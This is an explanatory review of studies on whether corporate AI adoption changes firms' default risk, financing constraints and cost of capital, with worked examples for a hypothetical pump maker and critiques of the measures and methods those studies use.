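Z = 1.2 × (working capital ÷ assets) + 1.4 × (retained earnings ÷ assets) + 3.3 × (operating profit ÷ assets) + 0.6 × (market value of shares ÷ liabilities) + 1.0 × (sales ÷ assets)

Working capital is what a company has in cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus what it must pay within a year. Retained earnings are the past profits it has kept. Altman's original cut-offs class a score below 1.81 as distressed and one above 2.99 as safe. Altman chose the weights to fit American manufacturers of the time, so they may suit a Chinese software company poorly. The formula also has no term for volatility, so two companies with the same ratios get the same score even if one has far more uncertain prospects.

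Distance to default does take volatility into account. The full formula, based on a 1974 model by the economist Robert Merton, is:

DD = [ln(V ÷ F) + (μ − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ√T)

V is the market value of the company's assets and F is its debt. μ is the expected growth rate of V, σ is the volatility of V, and T is the time until the debt is due, usually one year. Nobody can observe V or σ directly, so researchers estimate them from the share price. In Merton's model, shareholders keep whatever remains after the debt is paid and get nothing if the assets are worth less than the debt. A share therefore resembles an option to buy the assets for the amount of the debt, and an option-pricing formula links the share price to V and σ.

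This dependence on share prices is also the measure's main weakness. As with the Altman score, enthusiasm for a company's AI plans can make it look safer even though it has no more cash. The model also assumes that all the debt is due on one date, whereas a real company can run out of cash even when its assets are worth more than its debts.

Leverage is the simplest measure. It doesn't show how much the value of the assets varies or how soon the debt is due.

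Marlow Pumps shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose that before adopting AI, the company had working capital of 20 million, retained earnings of 25 million, operating profit of 10 million and sales of 100 million. It then sold shares, repaid 20 million of debt and launched its bolder products. The table holds the other accounting figures constant and sets μ to zero.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in risk |
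|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 50% | 30% | Lower |
| Altman Z-score | 2.5 | 3.3 | Lower |
| Distance to default | 6.9 | 5.6 | Higher |

The distances are larger than the 5 and 3.3 given earlier for Marlow because the full formula uses logarithms, but they move in the same direction. A researcher using Altman's score would put Marlow in the safe zone for the first time, just as the value of its business became twice as volatile.

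### Robots, talent and Liu, Gao and Chen

According to Rech and colleagues, Liu, Gao and Chen found that AI lowers financial risk by helping companies recruit talent, easing their financing constraints and raising their total factor productivity, which is the output they get from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs.

Rech and colleagues also cite the paper as an example of measuring AI by the spread of robots in an industry. If that description is right, the result is mainly about automation, like other findings based on robots. An industry-wide figure would also count a company with no robots as a heavy adopter if its competitors had bought them.

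The talent channel is plausible because good engineers may prefer an employer with modern technology and may help it avoid expensive mistakes. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that AI adoption brings in skilled people and that those people lower the company's risk. They would also need a measure of adoption that isn't based on hiring. Otherwise, the link between adoption and hiring would be true by definition.

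### Companies that advertise for AI specialists

Wang (2026), in *Can AI Talent Investment Reduce Corporate Risk?*, measured AI adoption by hiring. Wang matched more than two million online job postings to Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2024 and calculated the share that called for AI skills. This share averaged 1.5% and was zero in at least half of the observations. The study therefore tests whether companies looking for AI specialists are safer, not whether AI attracts talent.

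The main outcome is whether a company had the Chinese exchanges' "special treatment" label, which applied to about 2.9% of the observations. With firm and year effects included, a one-standard-deviation (4.5 percentage point) increase in AI share was associated with a 0.34 percentage point lower probability of having the label. That is about 12% of the average, which would be a substantial benefit if AI hiring had caused it.

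The timing makes this doubtful. About 80% of these labels follow two consecutive years of losses, according to research that Rech and colleagues cite. A company that received one in 2022 had usually lost money in 2020 and 2021, but Wang compares the label with job postings from 2022. Companies often cut hiring after two bad years, and specialists in a new technology may be among the first they stop hiring. Wang also sets the AI share to zero for a company with no postings, so a hiring freeze looks the same as a lack of interest in AI.

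A second outcome, the variability of operating profits, has a clearer timing problem. Wang calculates it over the four years before the year of the job postings, so those postings cannot have affected it. The link is also tiny, with a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI share going with a fall of less than half a percentile in a company's variability ranking.

Wang also compares two Chinese retailers, JD and Suning. JD raised its spending on research and development from 4.5 billion yuan to 6.7 billion in 2017 and used AI to forecast demand and run warehouses. Suning spent only about 1% of its revenue on research and bought other businesses, including 80% of Carrefour's Chinese operation for 4.8 billion yuan. In January 2025, a court in Nanjing ordered the reorganisation of 38 bankrupt Suning affiliates, which owed 238.7 billion yuan and had assets of 96.8 billion. Wang concludes that technology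 reduces risk only when it becomes part of a company's core operations. Wang may be right, but Suning's bad acquisitions could explain much of the difference.

Wang tested whether the link between AI hiring and the warning label depends on how productive a company already is. The coefficient on the AI share is about −0.05 for a company with average productivity, about −0.09 for one a standard deviation below average, and about −0.01 for one a standard deviation above. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant under a second method of estimating productivity.

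The link is stronger at less productive companies, so productivity may be a moderator. Wang interprets this pattern as support for a productivity channel, but that would require AI hiring to raise productivity, which the regressions do not test.

### A productivity gain that arrives late

The productivity channel depends on AI raising productivity, which is uncertain. Studies by Babina and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues found no overall link between AI and sales per worker in the United States. Rech and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chinese listed companies by Li, Zhang and Um, which found no link between AI and gross operational efficiency and a negative link with net efficiency.

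One possible reason is that the benefits come after the costs. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because a graph of performance dips before it rises. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. In their main survey, from 2021, plant managers reported whether they used AI for six tasks, such as scheduling production and forecasting sales, and whether they used specific technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some form of AI.

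Among plants with similar size, equipment, management and other traits, AI use one standard deviation higher went with productivity about 1.3% lower. Plants that expected the most from AI were probably more likely to adopt it, which would hide part of the loss. To address this, the study used whether the manager had reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle as an instrument for AI use. The estimated loss rose to 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or about 45%.

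A 45% productivity loss from a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use is hard to believe as a typical effect. McElheran and colleagues defend the estimate by citing an experiment in Indian factories, where better management had similarly large effects on productivity. But their estimate applies to plants whose AI use depends on whether they have the expertise, and those plants may have had unusual difficulties. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because a separate comparison of changes within companies between 2012 and 2017 also showed early losses.

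The study also helps explain the drop in productivity. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants suffered the largest losses. Many of them began tracking performance indicators and production targets less closely, which accounts for about a third of their decline in productivity. Young companies did better, especially those with a growth strategy.

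Companies that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster in revenue, employment and output per worker from then until 2021. That comparison covers only companies that survived, so it leaves out any adopters that the early losses put out of business, which are the companies a lender would most want to know about.

McElheran and colleagues did not measure default risk, but their results suggest how AI adoption could raise it at first and lower it later. Suppose Marlow still has its original debt of 50 million, and adopting AI costs it 5 million a year for three years and then earns it an extra 10 million a year. Over the first three years, its cushion shrinks from 50 million to 35 million. If a typical yearly swing is 10 million, the simple version of the measure falls from 5 standard deviations from default to 3.5. By the end of the fifth year, the cushion is 55 million, and Marlow is safer than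 it was before adopting AI.

A researcher with three years of data would conclude that AI makes companies riskier, but comparing the first and fifth years would suggest the opposite. Marlow might also fail before the fifth year if its bank demanded repayment in the third. The half-finished pumps would make failure more likely, because Marlow would have paid for the parts but could not yet sell the pumps.

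If investors expect the later gains, they may bid up the shares straight away. This would increase the distance to default, which is based on share prices, while the parts of the Altman score that depend on profits would fall in the same years.

### Can a company invest too much in AI?

Ren, Feng and Xiao argue in *AI's Double-Edged Sword* that AI lowers default risk when a company invests about as much in it as others do, and raises that risk when the company invests more. They studied Chinese listed companies between 2006 and 2023 and measured AI investment in four ways: AI-related assets, AI-related words in annual reports, a language model's ratings of managers' discussion of the business, and the share of job openings that were AI-related. The asset measure covers computers, servers and ordinary software, so it is closer to a measure of general IT spending than of AI investment.

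Overall, they found that more AI investment went with more default risk. With firm and year effects, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment went with a 0.6% to 1.4% lower distance to default the following year, and a lower distance means more risk. For an average company, this raises the estimated probability of default from 1.43% to between 1.48% and 1.55%. The negative relation is with distance to default, but the abstract describes it as "a negative overall relation between AI investment and credit risk", which could be misread as saying that AI made companies safer.

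The result also holds when Ren and colleagues use the Altman score. Du and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese companies that wrote more about AI, but they did not include firm fixed effects. Perhaps healthy companies write more about AI, while a company that increases its AI investment becomes slightly weaker for a time.

To find out whether the amount of AI investment matters, Ren and colleagues split each company's investment into two parts. The benchmark part follows the average investment of all companies in that year. The firm-specific part is how far the company's investment is above or below the level predicted from the benchmark and the company's own traits. Distance to default rose with benchmark investment and fell with firm-specific investment.

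The benchmark result could easily have another cause. The benchmark part is the same for every company in a given year, so Ren and colleagues had to leave out year effects to estimate its coefficient. The result therefore shows only that companies were further from default in years when average AI investment was higher. Distance to default depends heavily on the stock market. On the study's logarithmic scale, it averaged 0.78 overall but only about 0.3 in 2008 and 2015, both years of market turmoil. The largest benchmark effect comes from job postings. That series starts by pairing postings from 2014, when AI hiring was probably still low, with distances to default from 2015, when the market crashed. A recovering stock market could therefore produce the same result even if AI had no effect.

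Ren and colleagues also tried a separate benchmark for each industry. These benchmarks differ between companies in the same year, so the regressions could have included year effects, but the reported ones don't. The benchmark effect disappears for the asset measure and remains for the other three.

The firm-specific result adds nothing to the overall one, because the year effects in the overall regression already remove the benchmark. That leaves only the firm-specific part of total AI investment, so the two regressions differ only in the scale of the AI variable. Their t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) confirm this by matching to the second decimal for all four measures. The supposed good effect is therefore absent from the overall regression, so the overall relation is not the balance of good and bad effects that Ren and colleagues suggest.

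The estimates do not show that the benchmark is the best amount to invest, either. The regression fits one straight line through companies above and below the benchmark. Taken literally, that line implies that a company investing less than the benchmark is safer than one that matches it. To show that the benchmark is best, researchers would have to find that companies on both sides of it were riskier than those that matched it.

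A small, fairly consistent finding remains. When a company raises its AI investment relative to others, its distance to default shrinks slightly the next year, probably because of lower earnings. Companies that invested more than predicted had lower cash flow and returns on assets, but their cash flow was no more volatile. This looks more like an expensive investment that has not yet paid off than a move into riskier projects, and it fits the early losses in American factories.

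It is also possible that risky companies choose to invest more in AI. By some of the measures, firm-specific investment was higher at companies with volatile past profits or a chief executive who appeared overconfident. One of the five signs Ren and colleagues use to judge overconfidence is a high ratio of debt to share value, which is itself a reason to expect more defaults.

### Same kind of data, opposite signs

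Wang also estimated distance to default and found it was longer at companies with a larger AI share of job postings, but Ren and colleagues found it was shorter. Both studied Chinese listed companies and included firm and year effects, so the difference needs explaining.

Ren and colleagues compare companies with the same leverage and profitability, but Wang does not control for either. If companies that hire AI specialists also have less debt, their lower debt will make them look safer in Wang's regression but not in Ren and colleagues'. Wang also compares job postings with the distance to default in the same year, when financial trouble may already have stopped a company from hiring. Ren and colleagues measure default risk a year later.

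How the studies treat the companies closest to failure may matter too. In Wang's data, the distance to default goes as low as −8.9, which means the estimated value of a company's assets was far below its debts. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the distance, which does not exist for zero or negative numbers, so their regression cannot include companies with such values unless they first adjust the figures.

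The disagreement has little practical importance, because both estimates are too small to lead a lender to change the terms of a loan. In Wang's study, a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI share goes with a distance to default about 0.016 longer, where the average is 1.16. In the study by Ren and colleagues, it goes with a distance about 0.013 shorter for an average company, whose distance is about 2.2.

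### Forecasting which companies will get into trouble

If AI adoption helps predict distress, a lender may not need to know whether AI causes it. Rech and colleagues tested whether adoption helps with prediction, using 33,097 annual observations of Chinese non-financial companies from 2007 to 2023. They left out software and research companies, where writing about AI is routine. Their models used information from two years earlier to predict which companies would have the special treatment label.

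The study tested whether adding counts of AI words and AI patents to the five Altman ratios improved six machine-learning models' forecasts of distress. Each model was trained on 14 periods of different lengths and tested on 2023, when 51 of about 3,900 companies were in distress. The table gives averages over the 14 periods.

| Model | Distressed companies found without AI data | Change with AI data | Change in false alarms |
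|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 35.6 | +2.4 | −6 |
| Neural network | 37.4 | +2.0 | +87 |
| XGBoost | 35.0 | +1.4 | −62 |
| Support vector machine | 37.4 | +1.2 | −9 |
| Logistic regression | 35.9 | +0.1 | −17 |
| LightGBM | 36.3 | −0.5 | −23 |

Rech and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly one to three more distressed companies identified, which is true of four models. The neural network's gain came with 87 more false alarms. Even the random forest, which improved most, flagged about 590 companies, of which 38 were in distress. Those flags could help a bank decide which accounts to read closely, but a bank that refused credit to every flagged company would turn away more than 550 that did not get into trouble.

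A lender also could not count on the AI data to catch more distressed companies. When Rech and colleagues tested the six models on 2021 data, five found a smaller share of these companies with the AI data than without it. For 2022, three found a larger share and three a smaller one. The AI data still improved some other measures of accuracy in those years.

Rech and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, and found that the link between AI words and predicted distress risk depended on where the words appeared. More AI words in the whole annual report generally lowered the predicted risk, but more in the management discussion, the section where managers explain results and plans, tended to raise it, most clearly when they trained the model only on data from 2021 and 2022.

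The management discussion is part of the annual report, so the model counts its words twice. If two companies each mention AI 40 times, the model would tend to assign more risk to the one with 30 of those mentions in the management discussion than to the one with five there. Managers of struggling companies may have more reason to promise that AI will turn things round, or they may be describing real projects that are still losing money. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they count words in the whole report or only in the management discussion.

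Patents also gave mixed signals. Patents for AI inventions were linked to lower predicted risk, and patents for AI-related designs to higher risk. Some signals also changed direction depending on the training period. For one distressed company, the AI words raised the predicted risk when the model was trained on many years of data but lowered it when the model was trained only on data from 2021 and 2022. Lenders who use AI words this way would have to keep retraining their models.

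None of this shows that AI protects companies, because adopting AI may be a sign of financial health rather than a cause of it. Rech and colleagues describe their results as correlations and acknowledge that financially healthy companies can better afford the data, training and reorganisation that AI requires.

### Less debt or less credit

"Resilience" can also refer to a company's finances. Yang and Jin (2025), for example, use it this way in *Does AI Adoption in Financial Management Enhance Corporate Risk Resilience?*, a study of how AI adoption influences firms' financial stability. Leverage is one possible measure of that stability, since a company with less debt has smaller payments to make in a bad year, but it does not measure how well a company recovers from a shock.

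Leverage can also fall because a company is in trouble. Marlow cut its debt by selling new shares and kept all its assets. Suppose instead that its bank had refused to renew a loan of 25 million, and Marlow had sold machinery to repay it. Its assets would fall from 100 million to 75 million and its debts from 50 million to 25 million, so its leverage would drop from 50% to 33%. A researcher who looked only at leverage would record an improvement, even though Marlow would have fewer machines and no bank willing to lend to it when the next flood came.

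Lower leverage is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes it easier to raise money, because a company that can borrow more cheaply may well borrow more, which would raise its leverage. Researchers can tell whether raising money has become easier only if they also look at what companies pay for credit, whether banks turn them down, and whether they are selling shares to raise money.

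## Financing constraints as cause, condition and result

Suppose Marlow Pumps is considering an AI system that would cost 10 million and return 9% a year. The company's own funds cost it 7%, which is what shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk, and outside funds cost 11%. The investment is worth making if Marlow can pay for the system itself, but would lose money if it had to raise the whole amount from outside. If Marlow has 6 million of its own, the average cost of funds is 8.6% and the system is still profitable, but if it has only 4 million, the average cost is 9.4% and Marlow drops the project.

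The financing constraint is the gap between 7% and 11%. In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, Kaplan and Zingales (1997) define it this way and point out that nearly every company faces some gap, because even a small loan arrangement fee creates one. The size of the gap is therefore what matters. It can arise because lenders know less about a project than the managers do, or because they fear that managers will misuse the money. A company that can't get a loan for a project returning 5% is not constrained in this sense, since the project would not be worth funding even at 7%.

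### How the KZ index works

Researchers cannot observe this gap directly, because accounts do not list the projects a company dropped for lack of money. Many of them use the KZ index instead, which Kaplan and Zingales inspired but did not build. They read the annual reports of 49 US manufacturers that paid low dividends between 1970 and 1984, and that earlier researchers had classed as constrained. In only 15% of the annual observations did Kaplan and Zingales find any doubt that the company could have paid for more investment. Lamont, Polk and Saá-Requejo later estimated which accounting ratios best predicted these ratings. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, give the resulting formula, rounded here:

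KZ = −1.00 × (cash flow ÷ K) + 0.28 × Q + 3.14 × (debt ÷ (debt + equity)) − 39.37 × (dividends ÷ K) − 1.31 × (cash ÷ K)

K is the value of the company's property, plant and equipment a year earlier. Q, or Tobin's Q, is the market value of the company's assets divided by their value in the accounts. A higher score is supposed to mean a tighter constraint.

Suppose Marlow has cash flow of 10 million, 5 million in cash, and 50 million of property, plant and equipment, and pays a dividend of 1 million. Half of its funding is debt, and its market value equals its accounting value.

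| Ratio | Marlow's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow ÷ K | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Tobin's Q | 1.00 | +0.28 |
| Debt ÷ (debt + equity) | 0.50 | +1.57 |
| Dividends ÷ K | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Cash ÷ K | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| KZ index | | 0.73 |

If Marlow cancels the dividend and keeps the million in cash to help pay for its AI system, its score doubles to 1.49. It now counts as much more constrained on the index, although it has more of its own money to invest. The large weight on dividends comes from a sample of companies that paid hardly any, so there is little reason to expect it to suit companies that pay normal dividends.

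Tobin's Q causes another problem for research on AI. If investors like Marlow's AI plans and bid up its shares, Q and the KZ score both rise, even though Marlow could raise money more easily by selling shares. The same price rise would improve its Altman score.

Chen and colleagues estimated their own weights instead. They calculated five similar ratios for their Chinese companies, gave each company a point for every ratio above the median, and then estimated which weights on the ratios best predicted a company's total points. Taken literally, this method would count companies with plenty of cash as more constrained. The description probably contains a slip, because the scores run from −7.9 to 5.9, and scores that low are hard to produce unless some ratios have negative weights.

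A more serious difference from the original is that the Chinese weights are fitted to predict a total that comes from the same five ratios, so the index contains no independent evidence about which companies can raise money. Lamont and colleagues' weights were at least fitted to predict what two economists had concluded from reading annual reports.

### Do these indices find constrained companies?

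In *New Evidence on Measuring Financial Constraints*, Hadlock and Pierce (2010) repeated the reading exercise on a random sample of US companies from 1995 to 2004. Their results "cast serious doubt" on the KZ index. They found that a company's size and age predicted constraints better, and proposed an index based on those two traits alone.

Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist tested whether companies classed as financially constrained struggle to borrow. Interest payments reduce a company's taxable profit in the United States, so when a state raises its corporate tax, profitable companies there have a reason to borrow more. A constrained company would find that difficult. The study compared companies in states that raised the tax with companies in neighbouring states. The average listed company increased its long-term debt by about 1.3% of its assets. Among companies classed as constrained, the increase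 ranged from 1.2% to 2.1% across five popular measures, including the KZ index. Small private companies, which probably are constrained, showed no significant increase.

In a second test, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist looked at changes in state taxes on banks, which make lending more or less attractive. The supposedly constrained listed companies did not change their borrowing in response, so they could apparently find the money elsewhere. Many also sold new shares while increasing payouts to shareholders, which a company short of money would be unlikely to do. In the published version, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016) suggest that findings attributed to financing constraints may instead reflect a company's stage in its life cycle.

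The KZ index picks out companies with a lot of debt. In the US sample, long-term debt averaged 27.7% of assets at companies with high scores and 8.5% at those with low scores. Kim (2015) concludes that the index reflects financial distress more than constraint. These tests cover only American companies. An index that fails there could work better in China, where banks and the state have more influence over who gets credit, but Chen and colleagues do not test whether their index does.

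### Who can afford AI

Financing constraints can determine which companies adopt AI, and they can change how AI affects the companies that adopt it. AI can also change the constraints themselves. All three may be true at once, but testing each one requires a different comparison.

Financing constraints should affect adoption most where AI needs a lot of money up front. A company that rents a language model by the month needs little, but one that retrains its staff and reorganises its factory may first have to finance several years of losses, as the evidence on American manufacturers suggests. Companies that build AI infrastructure need far more, and even they can find investors reluctant. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had to offer an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of yield on the longest-dated part of a $25 billion bond sale in July 2026. Amazon is mainly a supplier of AI infrastructure,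 so its difficulty is weak evidence about the constraints on manufacturers that adopt AI.

If companies with easy access to money are more likely to adopt AI, adopters will have cheaper credit than other companies even if AI does nothing for them. Comparing the two groups after adoption would then make an advantage the adopters already had look like an effect of AI.

### Does AI add more risk at constrained companies?

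Chen and colleagues treat financing constraints as a condition, because constrained companies are more cautious with their money and so more likely to pass up good projects that they can't assess.

Marlow's 9% project shows how this could work. Suppose the 9% is an average of 13% when demand is strong and 5% when it is weak, with each equally likely. Without a forecast, a company that depends on outside money at 11% never invests, while a company with plenty of its own money, which costs it 7%, always does. With a reliable forecast, both invest only when demand will be strong. The same software therefore makes the constrained company take on more projects and the cash-rich company fewer, even though neither company's cost of funds has changed.

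Chen and colleagues found that each extra unit of the KZ index went with 0.00049 more volatility among adopters. They compare this with their estimate of 0.004 for AI's average effect:

0.00049 ÷ 0.004 = 12.25%

Both figures come from regressions without industry effects. With industry effects, the average effect is 0.002 and the extra volatility per unit of KZ score rounds to 0.001, so each unit adds at least a fifth of the average effect. The link between AI and volatility then disappears at a KZ score between about −0.3 and −3, depending on rounding, which is half a standard deviation to two standard deviations below the average. This roughly fits the example, in which cash-rich companies should not become more volatile.

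These effects are small, however. In the first estimate, a KZ score one standard deviation (1.7 units) higher is associated with an AI effect 0.00085 larger, or 1.4% of average volatility. When Chen and colleagues used the previous year's AI adoption and KZ scores, the extra effect remained but was less certain, and the KZ score's own association with volatility changed from positive to negative.

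Debt could also produce the result without any difference in managers' choices. Suppose AI adds 2 million to the typical yearly swing in the value of a business worth 100 million. Share volatility rises by 2 percentage points if the company has no debt, but by 4 points if it owes 50 million, because its shares are then worth half as much. Companies with high KZ scores tend to have more debt, so AI would appear to make them take more risk even if it affected every business equally. Chen and colleagues control for debt, but only for its direct link with volatility. To separate this explanation from theirs, they would also need to control for debt multiplied by AI adoption.

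### Why AI makes the KZ index a poor moderator

A moderator should describe the company before AI could have changed it. The KZ index does not do this when researchers measure it in the same year as adoption, because AI can affect every ratio in it. Buying the system uses cash, early losses reduce cash flow, and investors' enthusiasm raises Tobin's Q.

Suppose 100 constrained companies and 100 unconstrained ones adopt AI. In each group, volatility rises by 2 points at the half whose projects go well and by 6 points at the half whose projects go badly. The average effect is 4 points in both groups, so the constraint makes no difference. But the 50 constrained companies whose projects went well can then raise money more easily, and a researcher who measures constraints after that classifies them as unconstrained.

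| Class after adoption | Companies | Average rise in volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 50 | 6 points |
| Unconstrained | 150 | 3.3 points |

AI's success determined which companies were still constrained, so the researcher would mistakenly conclude that AI adds almost twice as much risk at constrained companies.

Using the previous year's figures, as Chen and colleagues did, does not solve this problem. Their AI variable and KZ index both come from that earlier year, and a company may have adopted AI well before then. It would be better to use each company's level of financing constraint from before it adopted AI.

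That also has a drawback, because constraints change. Cho, Görtz and colleagues trained a language model to find descriptions of financing constraints in the management discussions of US listed companies from 1993 to 2024. About half of the companies were unconstrained. Most of the rest expected constraints but did not yet face them. Companies that did face them often escaped within a year unless the problem was severe. A company's position in 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to its position in 2019. Cho and colleagues also criticise indices like KZ for relying on past accounts and so missing companies that are already saving cash because they expect trouble raising money.

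### Does AI make money easier to raise?

Liu, Gao and Chen treat easier financing as a result of AI and as a step towards lower financial risk. Their argument depends on financing constraints changing with AI adoption, although that change would make the constraints unsuitable as a moderator. Researchers still have to show that AI caused the change.

*The financial benefits of digital technology adoption* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese listed companies that adopted digital technology had a lower cost of capital and better access to outside funds. The paper attributes this to greater transparency, higher profits and more innovation. The benefit was larger for small companies and for raising money by selling shares. Digital technology covers much more than AI, so this supports Liu, Gao and Chen only indirectly.

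Li and colleagues (2024) found that US borrowers with AI staff paid lower loan spreads, the interest a bank charges above a benchmark rate. *Artificial intelligence adoption and credit ratings* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,566 bond ratings in China from 2010 to 2022 and found that companies that adopted AI had better ratings. It attributes the better ratings to higher productivity and more transparent information.

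The link was stronger at companies that did more earnings management, the use of freedom in accounting rules to make profits look the way managers want. AI may have made these companies' accounts more reliable, since they had the most room to improve. But managers who do this may also exaggerate what their companies do with AI, and rating agencies may have believed them, which would have the opposite implication for lenders.

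Chinese lenders seem to have rewarded companies for talking about AI for a time. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, measured AI washing as the amount a company wrote about AI beyond what its AI patents would predict. Before 2021, companies that did this a lot borrowed more cheaply than others. In 2021, China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, and lenders had more reason to check such claims. Afterwards, the cost of debt for AI-washing companies rose by 12.5 to 19.3 basis points relative to other companies.

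The average cost of debt in the sample was 1.69%, so this is a relative increase of about 7% to 11%. For a company with debts of 50 million, like Marlow, it adds 62,500 to 96,500 a year. The AI-washing companies still paid slightly less than the others on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The increase was larger where more analysts followed the company, and smaller where the company was near its banks or depended on a tight network of suppliers and customers. It was no larger at companies that regulators were investigating or punishing, so Xu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that lenders changed their behaviour without regulators forcing them to.

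Their measure would wrongly count a manufacturer like Marlow as an AI washer if it rents good forecasting software, describes it honestly and files no patents. Xu, Zheng and colleagues found that companies with high scores were more likely to break rules later, which suggests that the measure picks up some deception. But it probably also includes companies that really use AI, and they may bear some of the extra cost.

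Large benefits from easing financing constraints may be uncommon among listed companies. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist found signs of real constraints among small private companies and among listed companies with credit ratings below investment grade. Nearly all of the research on AI and risk leaves out private companies.

### When lenders charge more

Some American evidence suggests the opposite. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, studied 10,245 bonds from 800 US companies between 2021 and 2024. They measured each company's exposure to generative AI by the share of its work that the technology could do or help with. After ChatGPT's release, companies one standard deviation more exposed had credit spreads (the extra yield a bond pays over government debt) 6 to 8 basis points wider than otherwise similar companies.

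Average spreads in the whole sample fell over the period from about 162 to 135 basis points, so spreads for the exposed companies mostly fell less than for others. The result holds within industries, which makes it unlikely that lenders were just wary of technology companies. However, exposure is different from adoption, since a company whose staff mostly write and process documents is highly exposed even if it bans chatbots. Such a company may be risky because a competitor could use them.

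The shares of exposed companies rose in value over the same period. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty, which affects shareholders and lenders differently. Suppose Marlow owes 50 million and its business is equally likely to be worth 60 million or 140 million next year. Generative AI then changes these outcomes to 40 million and 180 million. The average value of the business rises from 100 million to 110 million, and the shareholders' average share rises from 50 million to 65 million, because they keep the gains and can't lose more than they own. The lenders, who would previously have been repaid in full in either case, now lose 10 million in the worse one.

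Spreads widened more at companies with weak credit, where lenders are more likely to lose money from a bad outcome. Spreads widened less at companies with strong governance, where lenders may worry less that managers will restructure the business at their expense.

### Cheaper debt and dearer equity

The loan and rating studies suggest that AI can make debt cheaper. The higher betas of companies that invest in AI suggest that it makes equity more expensive. The standard formula for what shareholders require is:

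Required return = risk-free rate + beta × equity premium

In the American study, a company's beta is an estimated 0.05 higher when its AI investment is one standard deviation higher. The equity premium is the extra return investors expect from the whole stock market over safe assets. If it is 5%, the higher beta adds 0.05 × 5%, or 0.25 percentage points, to the return they expect from the company's shares. The increase would be 0.1 points or less for three quarters of the companies in the study, but almost 2 points for the top 1%. The formula probably overstates the effect, because high-beta shares have historically earned less extra return than it implies.

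Debt can become cheaper at the same time because lenders and shareholders care about different outcomes. Suppose Marlow's business is normally worth 90 million in a weak economy and 110 million in a strong one, but in either case there is a 4% chance that an undetected fault in its pumps leaves the business worth 40 million. If that happened, lenders, who are owed 50 million, would lose 20% of their money, so they need about 80 basis points of extra interest to cover the average loss.

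Marlow now uses AI to catch half of these faults, and lenders need only 40 basis points. It also develops a line of smart pumps that sells only in good times, which raises the value of the business in a strong economy to 130 million. Lenders gain nothing from this because they are owed the same 50 million. The shareholders' stake used to range from 40 million to 60 million depending on the economy, and now ranges from 40 million to 80 million. Their stake is worth more but has a higher beta, so they require a higher return.

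AI's effect on the cost of debt therefore depends on how it changes a company's worst outcomes. Lending becomes safer if AI prevents disasters, even if it also makes good years better, but riskier if AI leads the company into a restructuring that might fail, even if shareholders like the plan.

The combined cost of debt and equity matters to the company. If Marlow is funded half by debt and half by equity, a rise of 25 basis points in its cost of equity cancels a fall of 25 in its cost of debt, ignoring tax. Twenty-five basis points is more than the bond-spread study found in either direction for a typical difference in exposure. Babina and colleagues' estimate for beta also roughly doubled when they removed the effect of debt, which would put the rise in the cost of funding the business as a whole nearer to half a percentage point. On these figures, a company that invests heavily in AI could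 easily have more expensive funding overall, even if its loans became cheaper.

This arithmetic conflicts with Li, Li and colleagues' finding that digital technology lowers the cost of capital, particularly for equity. Country alone does not explain the difference, because Chinese adopters of AI also had higher betas. Investors may want a higher return from a company they know too little about. Beta does not include that extra return, and better information could reduce it by more than the higher beta adds to the cost of equity. Alternatively, ordinary digital tools may make companies more transparent without giving them the growth options that AI does.

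### When investors cannot see how the AI works

AI can make a company easier or harder to understand. Moro Visconti (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cost of Capital*, proposes that AI affects the cost of capital in three ways. It can make cash flows easier to forecast. It can change the risk of extreme losses, including failures that hit many companies at once because they use similar systems. And it affects whether outsiders can check how the company makes decisions and who is responsible for them.

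Suppose better forecasts would justify cutting the interest rate on Marlow's loan by 40 basis points. Its software also decides which customers are allowed to pay late, and the bank can't find out how it makes those decisions. If the bank adds 35 basis points because of this, Marlow's rate falls by only 5 basis points, although its cash flow has improved a good deal. A study of average borrowing costs would find almost no benefit from AI, and might wrongly conclude that the software did not work.

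Moro Visconti expects companies to get cheaper funding only if they disclose enough about their AI, and control it well enough, for investors to trust it. He does not test this theory, but some evidence fits it. Spreads widened less at well-governed American companies, and Chinese lenders stopped giving a discount to companies that exaggerated their use of AI once the lenders had a reason to look more closely.

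His expectation that mature companies and debt markets should benefit most fits the evidence less well. Li, Li and colleagues found larger benefits for small companies and for equity. Small companies may have had more to gain because investors knew so little about them before. Researchers could test this by following companies from before they adopted AI and comparing the change in borrowing costs between those that let outsiders audit their systems and those that do not.

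## Resilience: recovery from disasters and the pandemic

A company that can borrow cheaply may still lose a month of production when a river floods its factory. The damage depends on how far output falls, how long it takes to settle, and whether it returns to its old level. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a flood hits two pump makers, Alder and Birch, which each normally make 100 pumps a day. Alder makes none for three days, then 95 a day from then on because it has lost a customer. Birch makes 70 a day for thirty days and then returns to 100. Alder's output falls further and recovers faster, but only Birch's recovers fully.

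| Pumps lost in | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The first week | 320 | 210 |
| The first 30 days | 435 | 900 |
| The first year | 2,110 | 900 |

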